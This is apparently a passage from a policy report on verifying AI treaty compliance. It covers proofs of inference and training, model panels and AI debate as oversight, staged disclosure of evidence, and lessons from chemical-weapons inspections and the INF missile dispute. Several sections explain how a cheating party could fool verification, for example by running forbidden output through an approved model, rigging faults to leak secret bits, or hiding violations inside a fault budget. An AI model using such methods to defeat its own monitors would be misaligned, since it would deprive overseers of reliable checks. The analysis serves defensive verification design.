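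Replaying training has had some success on a small scale. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes an audit that seals records of a fine-tuning job and later repeats selected parts. Using a deterministic form of arithmetic, the audit exactly reproduced all 2,100 steps it tested, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the two models with full runs, the arithmetic changed accuracy by at most 0.011 percentage points. A leading company's training run may occupy thousands of chips for months, and nobody has published an exact replay of a run that size.

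Karvonen and colleagues took the other approach and measured honest variation. When a language model picks its next token at random, a number called the seed fixes the random choices. If the inspecting party knows the seed, it can run the declared model over the finished text and see which token the model should have picked at each point. In their tests, over 98 percent of the tokens matched. Where a token does not match, the method scores how far it fell short of the expected one, then averages the scores over many tokens.

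The method was tested on whether it could detect someone secretly running a cheaper, compressed version of the declared model. With 300 tokens, it distinguished a heavily compressed version from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method did worse when the honest runs came from different types of chip, because their results vary more. Under those conditions, it failed to detect a slight increase in the randomness of one model's choices. A treaty violator that substituted an entirely different model should be much easier to catch.

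A faster version compares compressed samples of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect heavy compression of the model. But it shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A state could write a text with a forbidden model and then run it through the approved one to produce matching values. The seed-based method is much harder to fool this way, because the approved model would have had to pick nearly every token.

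Statistical checks bring back the problem of false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues judged their tests at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, which would produce 30 false findings a day if 3,000 honest computations were checked daily. The parties could set a stricter limit and examine more tokens. A determined state could still hide a little information within the variation the tests tolerate, which exact replay would not allow.

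### Proving a computation without showing it

Replay requires somebody to feed the secret data into a computer that the inspecting party helped to choose. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need because it lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A common illustration involves two balls, one red and one green, and a colorblind man to whom they look the same. His friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is red. The man hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 right answers the man knows that the balls differ, but he still cannot tell which is red.

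For a computation, the statement might be that the approved model, applied to the record behind this hash, gives this output. Software breaks the computation into a huge number of small equations, such as *a* × *b* = *c*. The prover, here the accused, commits to all the intermediate values and combines the equations into polynomials that satisfy a certain identity only if every equation holds. The verifier then picks a random point and checks the identity there. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the verifier chooses among *N* points, a false proof passes such a check with a probability of at most

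*d* / *N*

In zkLLM, a proof system for language models by Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), *N* is about 2²⁵⁴, so the probability is negligible. The commitments let the verifier check the value at the chosen point without learning the values at other points, and added random numbers hide what that one value would reveal.

The drawback is the computing time. Sun and colleagues proved a computation by the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's language model. On one chip, committing to the model took 986 seconds and making the proof took 803 seconds. The proof was 188 kilobytes, and the verifier could check it in about four seconds.

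The 803 seconds reported for zkLLM is the time to prove one sequence of 2,048 tokens, the length Sun and colleagues used in their tests. That is about 13 minutes for the whole sequence, or 0.4 seconds a token. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an earlier calculation that treats 803 seconds as the time for one token, which makes zkLLM look thousands of times slower and implies that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days to prove.

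The 18-day figure assumes a separate proof for each token. Once the answer exists, that is unnecessary, because a single pass over the finished text gives the model's prediction at every position. By the same calculation, the commitment would take 23 days, but the prover makes it only once for each model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also reports measuring zkLLM at 388 seconds on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, where Sun and colleagues had reported 620.

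Proofs have become faster since then, although the published figures come from different models and machines. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves complete answers by certifying the finished text. It reports 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Using several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. Verification takes one to four seconds. DeepProve's speed is hard to compare with zkLLM's because Gailly and colleagues describe zkLLM as covering only parts of the process, whereas Sun and colleagues present it as a proof of the entire computation.

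In a talk in May 2026, a researcher reported proving GPT-2's output in 1.5 seconds a token, down from 3,600 seconds three years earlier. The researcher's *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) also reports that proving has typically taken over 1,000 times as much computation as running the model. Arun and colleagues put the figure at 10,000 times or more.

Companies have also entered the field. The startup Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for the much larger Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, on a single chip. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the company has not published its proof system, its proving time or anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurement. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented a system called FlashProve. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance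 with agreements on the pace of AI development.

Proofs are more practical in a dispute than in everyday service, because only the sampled or disputed records need one. At zkLLM's speed, proving 3,000 records a day, each 2,048 tokens long, would keep about 28 chips busy. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a model 100 times larger would need about 2,800 chips, which would be expensive but affordable for a state that trains such models.

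Proofs of training are further behind. Arun and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a model with only 125 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a proof of training designed for large language models. In a proposal for verifying the training of the most advanced models, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang acknowledge that, according to recent analyses, zero-knowledge proofs are impractical at that scale. They add that rules which classify models by training compute still depend on self-reporting, because no technical method can verify how much compute was used.

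Parties that will accept weaker guarantees can use faster checks. In one proposal, from a paper that retimed zkLLM, the prover commits to all the model's internal values, which takes about six milliseconds, and then reveals only those on a few paths through the model. The proof no longer rests on hard mathematical problems, and it contains some of the real internal values, so the accused gives up a little secrecy for a large gain in speed.

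### Why no proof settles what a record means

Suppose an agreement forbids research that automates AI development, and the inspector flags a program that writes, tests and improves its own scheduling software for a data center. The accused calls this maintenance, but the other side calls it a prototype of an automated researcher. Both accept that the file is genuine and that the program ran as declared, so hashes and proofs cannot help settle the dispute.

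A zero-knowledge proof needs a statement that a computer can test exactly, and a computer can't test "automates the development of AI" that way. The parties could replace it with a measurable limit, for example on the amount of computing power in one training run. Replaying the computation can then show whether a state respected the limit, but the state could respect it and still defeat its purpose by splitting one large run into several. Baker and colleagues note that even perfect verification of a technical rule does not show that the rule serves the policy behind it.

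Alternatively, the parties could define a breach as whatever the agreed inspector model flags. The accuser could then prove that the inspector returned "breach". But that proof would do little to satisfy an accused state that thinks the inspector misunderstood its code, because it shows only that the verdict was computed correctly. Some of the evidence has to come from a person with access to the record or from another model.

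### Second opinions from other models

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from a model with a different design, training data and developer, since copies of the inspector would share its mistakes. If three models were each right 85 percent of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 94 percent of the time. If they all made the same errors, the vote would be no more accurate than any one of them.

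An accused state would prefer a panel of models that tends to acquit, and could train a model to overlook the state's style of code. To guard against this, the parties could approve a pool of models before the first inspection, test them all on the same cases, and draw the panel at random after an alarm. The models would have to run inside the sealed environment in the accused state's facility, so a company whose best model is secret may refuse to lend it.

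If models that usually agree on clear violations split on the scheduling program, the rule is probably unclear on that case. The parties then have more reason to clarify the rule than to punish anybody.

### Debate between AI advocates

An alternative to voting is debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers before a less capable judge. In a disputed inspection, both advocates could read the whole record inside the sealed environment, while the judge outside saw only their arguments. Each advocate might also reveal one short passage, which the judge could check against a hash tree to confirm that it came from the record.

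One passage can be enough to support an accusation, because the accuser has to show only that a violation exists somewhere. The accuser's advocate might reveal a line in which the scheduling program redesigns a language model, and the advocate for the accused could answer with the passage showing that this was a disabled test. Innocence is harder to show this way if it depends on something being absent from the whole record. A 200-word passage also holds roughly a kilobyte, far more than a one-word verdict, and the advocates would have to choose it with the secrets in mind.

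Researchers first studied debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the results are mixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges heard either two opposing advisers or a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with the single adviser. When a person played that role, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An inspector that explains its own alarm with nobody to contradict it is in the same position as the single adviser.

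*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that early experiments on questions about long reading passages often found no benefit from debate over simpler methods. In the paper's own method, the two AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a few small points that the judge can check. This improved the judges' accuracy by 12.9 percent on average and by up to 27.5 percent in some conditions. The procedure resembles refereed delegation, except that the judge checks a point of interpretation instead of a step of arithmetic. But it depends on cooperation, and the advocate of a guilty state has a strong incentive to keep the disagreement broad.

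Whether the judge is a person or a machine also seems to matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people benefited from debate more consistently than AI judges did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after hearing a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent. The fall is slightly more likely than the improvement to be due to chance. The parties would therefore have to test the judge they plan to use.

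Debate also becomes less reliable as the advocates grow stronger relative to the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of supervision in which debate did best at a given gap in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the gap widened. A state would send the strongest advocate it could build, so the gap could be wide. These experiments mostly use questions with known answers, and a dispute over what "automates the development of AI" means may have no known answer.

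Even a good judge's ruling can leave substantial doubt about whether a state broke the rule. Suppose the judge is right 90 percent of the time, for guilty and innocent states alike. If fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true, as in the earlier example of an inspector without a recheck, a ruling of "breach" raises the probability of a real violation only to about 7.5 percent. If an independent recheck has already raised the share of true alarms to 89 percent, the same ruling raises the probability to nearly 99 percent, but a ruling of "compliant" still leaves a 47 percent chance that the state broke the rule.

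## Disclosing evidence in stages

A judge's ruling can leave so much doubt that the inspecting party will want more evidence. Staged disclosure releases it a little at a time and stops once only one explanation remains. The parties have to agree on the steps before the first alarm, because afterward each side will know which steps would help its case.

### Cheating, faults and misjudgments

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya uses "the attribution problem" to mean the difficulty of determining why a check failed. The accused may have tried to hide something, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or the evaluation software may have misjudged an unusual case.

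If the accused can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, cheating becomes less risky and inspection deters less, but if the inspecting party treats every bug as a deliberate breach, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

Cankaya wants the parties to test the system in advance to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. He also wants them to agree on a procedure for escalating disclosure and investigation until they can attribute an anomaly to technical error or malice. He leaves the design open and asks which lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological inspections would carry over.

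Some disputes fit neither category. When two states disagree about whether a rule covers leftover code, both may be sincere and all the equipment may have worked. Evidence can also disappear, since Baker and colleagues suggest that inspected parties might protect users' privacy by storing some data for only a few days, especially when checks have found no discrepancy. The procedure therefore needs default outcomes for such cases. For example, a sincere dispute over a rule could end with a clearer rule and no penalty, while missing data could count against the accused if the agreement required them to keep it.

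### Responses to an ambiguous finding

Baker and colleagues list possible responses to an inconclusive finding in order of severity. The mildest is a request for clarification. They cite arms control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts from both sides, whose only purpose is to preserve the agreement by dealing promptly with misunderstandings and technical violations.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, the inspecting party can investigate the suspicious facility, organization or employees more closely, for instance by sampling more records, interviewing more people or running new tests. Similarly, the IAEA can have a nuclear facility retake its inventory, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues add that the cost gives the inspected party a reason to keep careful records. That incentive does little good when the inspector's own mistake caused the alarm.

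The next response is more intrusive verification, in which the tests can output more than a yes or no, or more people can look at the evidence. Baker and colleagues would begin with the accused's own employees who know the material best. In the extreme case, the inspecting party would read the accused's code, which would end confidentiality.

The last two responses do not require disclosing any evidence. In an emergency, the inspecting party could demand that the accused state switch off some or all of its AI data centers during the investigation. This would show that no violation was continuing on the declared machines, but at a high economic cost. The parties could also impose part of a penalty, or a full penalty with some probability, so that a state cannot build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones. An innocent state would then sometimes be penalized for an anomaly it did not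 cause.

### One alarm, step by step

In the earlier example, the parties agree to declare every AI training run above a certain size. The inspecting party challenges 3,000 stored hashes, and the sealed evaluation environment returns "breach" for 12 of them, all from the same week. The accused party says these records come from a weather simulation. The parties could handle the alarm as follows.

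| Step | What comes out, and who sees it | Secrets at risk | Innocent explanation it tests | If the accused refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | "Breach" and 12 hashes, to both sides | About 110 bits | None | It cannot |
| Rerun | The same verdict or a different one, to both sides | One bit | Faulty equipment | It fails the challenge |
| Clarification | The accused's explanation, to the inspecting party | As much as the accused chooses to tell | A clerical mistake in the manifest | The focused search starts at once |
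| Focused search | Yes-or-no results on related evidence, to both sides | A few dozen bits | An isolated misjudgment | Breach of procedure |
| Fuller answers | Reasons and confidence levels from fixed lists, to both sides | About 76 bits, plus some detection methods | A misjudgment that repeats | Breach of procedure |
| Human review | The 12 records, to a few agreed experts who report on a fixed form | Whatever the experts remember | An unclear rule, or a mistake that AI models share | Presumed breach, unless it offers other evidence |

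The rerun is useful even when two computers agreed on the alarm. A stray bit in one computer cannot explain such an alarm, but a fault in the device that feeds the same data to both could. The parties can therefore load the stored data again through different equipment. Cankaya also recommends at least three computers, one of them trusted by a third party. If one computer disagrees with the other two, it is probably the faulty one.

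An explanation such as "the job was a weather simulation" proves little by itself, because a guilty state would say the same. It helps because the accused must commit to it before knowing what the investigators will check next. If the accused states when the job started and how many chips it used, the sealed computers can compare those details with the records. The accused could tell the inspecting party only that the job was a weather simulation and give it a hash of the other details. If a clerk listed the job under the wrong heading, the accused can correct the manifest and the computers can check the correction.

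The focused search looks at other records from the same machines and week. A weeks-long training run would leave thousands of suspicious records, whereas an isolated misjudgment would leave only a few. If the inspector misreads every weather simulation, more records of the same kind would not help, so the search also needs other evidence, such as power readings or a different model's opinion. Thirty yes-or-no results would reveal at most 30 bits of information.

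At the next step, the inspector picks one of eight agreed reasons for each flagged record and gives its confidence on a ten-point scale. For 12 records, this takes about 76 bits. Rowstron similarly suggests that the system could report probabilities instead of a one-word result. If the system keeps an encrypted report of the inspector's reasoning, as Rowstron's does, an innocent state could also open that report.

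In chemical analysis, a small amount of well-chosen information can remove many false alarms. Weapons inspectors identify chemicals with an instrument that breaks molecules apart and compares the pattern of fragments with a library. Some harmless chemicals have patterns much like those of nerve agents. In *Possible False Positive Identifications in Gas Chromatography/Mass Spectrometry (GC/MS) Analysis*, Mallard (2008) found that most of the possible mix-ups with the most strictly controlled chemicals involved a single family. Adding the retention index, a measure of how long a substance takes to travel through the instrument, eliminated every mix-up Mallard had found in that family. Mallard had too little data to be sure about a second family.

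Human review starts with the accused's own staff. They already know its secrets, so their testimony exposes no secrets, but they may be afraid to contradict their government. Outside experts would then read the 12 records with the unrelated parts hidden. They can judge whether the rule covers an unusual program, which a rerun can't settle, but they can't be made to forget what they read. If the experts disagree, an arbiter has to rule.

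The procedure works only if few alarms reach human review. Suppose the earlier steps clear 95 percent of false alarms, and the inspector is the one described earlier, which screens a million items a day. If the recheck were fully independent of the screening, about 37 alarms a year would enter the procedure and about two would reach human review. If half of the screening's false alarms recurred in the recheck, about 900 a year would reach human review, nearly all of them about innocent work.

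### What a refusal shows

Nuclear inspectors can presume that a state is hiding a violation if it refuses to cooperate, and Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could allow the same presumption. The agreement could also make refusal itself a violation. Whether a refusal is good evidence of guilt depends on what the accused would have to reveal.

Let *s* be what the secrets exposed at some step are worth to the accused, and *R* the penalty for refusing. Ignoring the risk that the step wrongly confirms the alarm, an innocent state cooperates if *s* is smaller than *R*. A guilty state also has to consider the probability *q* that the step exposes it and the penalty *L* for a proven breach. Only guilty states refuse when

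*s* < *R* < *s* + *qL*

If the penalty for refusing is higher still, guilty states cooperate too and risk exposure.

A rerun reveals almost nothing, so even a small penalty makes refusal strong evidence of guilt. Human review of a new training method could harm a state more than any penalty the parties would accept for refusing. Innocent states would then refuse as well, and the inspecting party would learn little from a refusal. This is the main reason to start with the steps that reveal the least. For the same reason, the penalty for refusing should rise as the steps become more intrusive, and an innocent state should have another way to clear itself when complying would do it too much harm.

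### Alarms and faults as spying tools

An inspecting party could raise alarms to obtain secrets. It might write a screening test that flags any unfamiliar training method, call the result a suspected breach, and press for human review. Cankaya's design offers some protection, because a simple device could refuse to run software unless both sides have signed it. But the inspected party might sign a test without recognizing its real purpose.

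The parties could also limit how many alarms reach the intrusive steps. *Article X*, part of a draft AI treaty, proposes at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, by inspectors whom both the accuser and the accused have approved. The inspectors would pass on only the information that bears on the treaty. If the accuser learns only the inspectors' conclusion, it gains little by raising a false alarm. Fining the accuser for every alarm that proves false would be a mistake, because even an honest accuser will usually be wrong when real breaches are rare.

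The inspecting party could also use equipment faults to extract secrets. Its computer reads confidential data inside the sealed environment, and the party could rig it to give a wrong answer whenever a certain bit of the data is 1. The two computers would then disagree, revealing the bit. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits can matter, and asks what leakage from faults and retries, if any, would be acceptable.

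He counts one bit for each deliberate fault, but the choice of which check to spoil can carry more. One fault can convey up to 11.6 bits because it can occur in any of 3,000 checks, and ten faults can convey about 94 bits. If faults were limited to ten and the environment released only their total at the end of the period, at most 3.5 bits would leak, but the delay would slow the investigation of real faults.

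A fault budget, the number of faults the parties agree to tolerate before they investigate, also lets a cheating state pass off some violations as faults. Suppose honest equipment produces one unexplained disagreement in every 10,000 checks. A cheating state breaks the rules in one of every 1,000 computations and rigs its own computer to disagree whenever the inspecting party samples one of those computations. In 3,000 checks, an honest state would average 0.3 disagreements and the cheating state 3.3.

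| Faults tolerated in 3,000 checks | Chance that an honest state exceeds the budget | Chance that the cheating state exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 96% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 64% |
| 5 | Less than 0.001% | 12% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.06% |

A budget that looks generous to engineers can therefore make cheating almost safe. Counting faults over a longer time helps a good deal, though the inspecting party would have to wait longer for a result. Over ten such periods, the honest state would average three disagreements and the cheating state 33. A budget of eight would then lead to an investigation of the cheating state almost every time and of the honest state 0.4 percent of the time.

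These calculations assume that the parties know how often honest equipment fails, which is one reason for the advance testing that Cankaya wants. The parties could also reduce the number of unexplained faults by using a third computer or by searching for the step at which two computers' results first differ. Either method can often identify the machine that departed from the agreed program. The budget would then have to cover only the faults that neither method can explain.

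### How the Chemical Weapons Convention limits abuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles accusations in stages. Article IX lets a state that doubts another's compliance ask for clarification (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The other state has ten days to answer and must explain how its answer resolves the doubt. If the accuser is not satisfied, it can turn to the Executive Council, the governing body of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Council can ask for more information, have experts examine it, and hold a special session.

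At any point, the accuser can instead demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other state's territory, but it must submit all the appropriate information behind its suspicion. The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The two states in the dispute have no vote. Afterward, the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs. An accuser that was honestly mistaken is not at fault under this rule.

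*Article X* would reverse the vote, allowing an inspection only if a majority of its council approved. That would block more of the abusive requests, but it would also make it easier for a powerful state's allies to protect it from inspection.

Once inspectors arrive, the rules of managed access apply, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The inspectors begin with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable. The inspected state may cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers, and limit how many buildings inspectors may choose to enter. It may also restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals, so that the analysis discloses only a verdict.

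In return, an inspected state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way. If it has covered a machine, for instance, it might lift part of the cover or let inspectors look in from the doorway. An AI agreement could copy this duty by requiring a state that refuses to show its code to offer other evidence, such as power records or a zero-knowledge proof.

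The convention's timetable would work less well for data. A state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. That is long enough to remove a great deal of evidence, so the inspectors watch the exits in the meantime and can check departing vehicles. But someone could delete a file in seconds without the inspectors at the exits noticing. Hashes stored beforehand would reveal the deletion but not prevent it.

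OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, a poster from about 2014, says that companies sometimes insist on a restricted mode of analysis to protect trade secrets, and that this can keep chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample. It lists false positives among the biggest challenges because a wrong result can have serious political consequences.

The OPCW keeps enough of each sample for others to check. Inspectors divide the sample into eight portions, use two on site, give one to the inspected state and reserve five for outside laboratories. If the sample leaves the site, at least two of these laboratories test it. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification* describes the yearly tests that the laboratories must pass. The organizers hide chemicals in samples that may also contain distractions such as diesel fuel, and a laboratory that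 reports a wrong identification loses its status. The parties to an AI agreement could similarly test a pool of models every year and drop any model that raised a false alarm.

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms in 31 past agreements. International bodies ran only 21 percent of all the mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections. Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters in adversarial situations. The numbers are small, however, and agreements between two states rarely have such a body.

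Having a procedure does not guarantee that states will use it. By the time of its poster, the OPCW had never needed to carry out a challenge inspection. More than a decade later, it was still reporting on its preparedness in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

The current dispute over Sudan shows how an accusation can stall in the early steps. The United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons and imposed sanctions. Sudan set up its own committee to investigate, and the OPCW received an interim report from it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*. Sudan also told the OPCW's Executive Council that nobody could assess the allegations objectively without the information behind them, Sudan Tribune reported. Russia made a similar complaint when the United States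 accused it of testing a banned missile.

In July 2026, the US State Department said that Sudan's committee was no substitute for an independent OPCW inspection. Sudan replied that Washington had ignored its offer to receive American experts, according to Sudan Tribune (2026). By late November, some states had asked for clarification under Article IX, and the OPCW's director-general was appealing to governments to share any relevant information, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026).

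## Three contested accusations in arms control

Russia denied testing the 9M729, a cruise missile at the center of a dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States released its evidence in pieces between 2013 and 2019, so it is fairly clear what each piece changed. The other two cases went differently, largely because other parties also had evidence. One involved accusations against Iran over its nuclear program, and the other a 1997 earthquake that American officials took for a Russian nuclear test.

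### A violation without a name

The INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Each side inspected the other's missile sites until the treaty's inspection period ended in 2001. After that, each relied on its own intelligence.

The United States noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008, according to press reports summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. American diplomats raised it with Russia in May 2013 and began briefing NATO allies in January 2014. In July 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in its annual compliance report, which did not name the missile, cite any evidence, or give the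 number or dates of the tests. A senior official told Arms Control Today that the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in the finding.

Outsiders had to guess which missile the report referred to. Unconfirmed accounts focused on the R-500, a short-range cruise missile that was already known, but the State Department later said the offending missile was a different one.

Russia called the accusation unsupported. Leitenberg (2019) compares its reply, in effect "show us your evidence", with Soviet denials that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke an earlier treaty on missile defenses. The Soviet government admitted that violation in 1989. But an innocent state would also ask for evidence, so the request alone is only a weak sign of guilt.

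Russia had received more information than the public. According to Arms Control Today, the State Department's 2017 list of what it had given Moscow included Russia's internal designation for the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. These details would have allowed Russia to identify the missile the United States meant, but they did not prove how far it could fly.

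The Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for such disputes, had no neutral member who could rule on them. It met in November 2016 and made no progress. Russia apparently deployed the missile the following month.

### The name and the two kinds of test

On November 29, 2017, Christopher Ford of the National Security Council publicly identified the missile as the 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. The American missile researcher Jeffrey Lewis had learned the name from a leak in 2015, but Russia could ignore a leak more easily than an official statement.

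Russia denied to the United States until 2017 that the missile existed, according to the Dutch government's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018), a letter to the Dutch parliament. After Washington published the missile's name, Russia acknowledged that it existed but said it complied with the treaty. This change of story is evidence against Russia, but weaker evidence than a confession, because states often conceal legal weapons too.

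On November 26, 2018, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia had launched the 9M729 missile to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometers. Four days later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published the most detailed version of the US case against Russia, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*.

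Coats explained that the treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land at any range, as long as it intended to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometers, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometers. Either test might look legal to an observer who did not know that both involved the same missile, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile of banned range.

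The American case therefore depended on showing that both launchers had fired the same missile. Coats said that they had, but did not say how the United States knew. SIPRI's *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control* notes that the 9M729 closely resembles the Kalibr, a naval missile that Russia could legally test from land. The claim was open to challenge because an observer without very good evidence could mistake one for the other. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that this complexity partly explains why the Obama administration had not released a "smoking gun".

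Publishing the proof could also have shown Russia how American intelligence tracked its missiles. ODNI accused Russia of demanding more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. According to The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims*, Russia said Washington had invented the charge to learn about Russian missiles. Each government could thus present its refusal to answer as a defense against spying.

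### The allies, the canister and the end of the treaty

NATO's statements grew more definite. In December 2017 the alliance said the 9M729 missile raised serious concerns. In July 2018 it called a violation the "most plausible assessment" unless Russia gave a credible answer. On December 4, 2018, NATO foreign ministers said the allies had concluded that the missile violated the treaty.

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Missile Misdemeanours* (2019) calls the private sharing of American intelligence decisive in bringing the allies to a common position. The Dutch government went further, writing on November 27, 2018, that it could independently confirm that Russia was introducing a ground-launched missile with a range banned by the INF Treaty. But it published no evidence. In *Termination of the INF Treaty must be prevented at all costs* (2019), the SP, a Dutch opposition party, complained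 that even members of parliament had seen no proof.

Politics may also have affected the timing. On October 20, 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, which surprised European governments. The allies' firm finding came about six weeks later, when they had a strong interest in appearing united. Outsiders could not tell how much of their agreement was based on the intelligence.

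At a final meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not reach a banned range. In return, Russia wanted the United States to demonstrate that its missile-defense launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. Washington refused and demanded that Russia destroy the 9M729. Andrea Thompson, an American under secretary of state, said that inspecting the missile would not confirm how far it could fly.

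Her objection has some merit. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly before running out of fuel, regardless of how far it had flown in a test. Inspectors cannot determine that range by looking at the outside of the missile, and Russia could shorten a demonstration flight by loading less fuel. Inspectors who could measure the tank and weigh the fuel would learn much more about the range, but also about the missile's design.

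On January 23 Russia went ahead with its own display of the missile's launcher and canister. It said the 9M729 was 53 centimeters longer than a permitted missile, the 9M728, because it had a larger warhead and a different guidance system. It gave the 9M729's range as 480 kilometers and the 9M728's as 490. American and NATO officials stayed away, calling the event a publicity exercise. American intelligence reportedly concluded that the equipment on show did not match the 9M729 it had observed.

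The analyst Pavel Podvig took the briefing more seriously. In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), he pointed to a Russian general's statement that all surface-to-surface missile tests at the site between 2008 and 2014, except tests of intercontinental missiles, had stayed below the treaty limit. Coats had said that Russia tested the 9M729 there to well over 500 kilometers. The two statements contradict each other unless the general's wording left out some tests. Podvig urged the United States to say directly that the Russian statement was false, but expected it to repeat its old talking points.

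On February 2, 2019, the United States gave formal notice that it would withdraw, and Russia suspended its own participation. The treaty lapsed on August 2. No arbiter had ruled on the accusation, and Russia still denied it.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest monitoring systems in nuclear arms control detected every known serious attempt at a violation, including the development of a banned type of missile. By that measure, monitoring of the INF Treaty succeeded, but it did not save the treaty. The evidence convinced American officials, but neither Russia nor the public was ever obliged to accept it.

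Physical evidence appeared only after Russia fired the 9M729 in its war against Ukraine. Balmforth (2026), in *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*, reported on photographs of debris, some of it marked "9M729". Lewis said the pieces appeared to come from that missile, and analysts at the defense intelligence company Janes thought it highly likely. Ukrainian prosecutors say a 9M729 that hit a house in October 2025 had flown more than 1,200 kilometers, two and a half times the range Russia had stated.

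Reuters, which published the report, could not verify where or when the photographs were taken, and the distance comes from a country at war with Russia. Even if the distance is correct, a flight in 2025 does not show exactly what the missile could do ten years earlier, since Russia could have modified it after the treaty ended. The flight still makes the American account considerably more likely.

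### Would earlier disclosure have helped?

The strongest evidence for earlier disclosure is that Russia stopped denying the missile existed after Ford named it. The House of Commons Defence Committee cites this as proof that publishing intelligence works. If Washington had published the name in 2014, it would have revealed little about the missile itself and spared outsiders from studying the wrong one. Russia apparently didn't deploy the 9M729 until more than two years later, so the missile would also have been easier for Moscow to give up in 2014.

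But the name did not change Russia's conduct. By the end of 2016 Moscow had received the names of the manufacturers and the coordinates of the tests, so it could hardly have misunderstood the charge. By the American count it then deployed several battalions of the missile, and it was still adding to them a year after Ford's speech. Russian leaders had disliked the treaty for years. In 2007 President Putin complained that it bound only the United States and Russia while other countries built such missiles. Testimony published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017) held that no "magic bullet" would compel Russia to comply.

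The committee also recalls the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States showed the United Nations Security Council photographs of Soviet missiles and undermined Soviet denials. Those photographs showed what was forbidden, the missiles in Cuba, but a photograph of the 9M729 would not show its range. To prove the violation, Washington would probably have had to release flight data, which would have revealed much more to Russia about American sensors. The committee recommended publication only if it did not compromise sources and methods.

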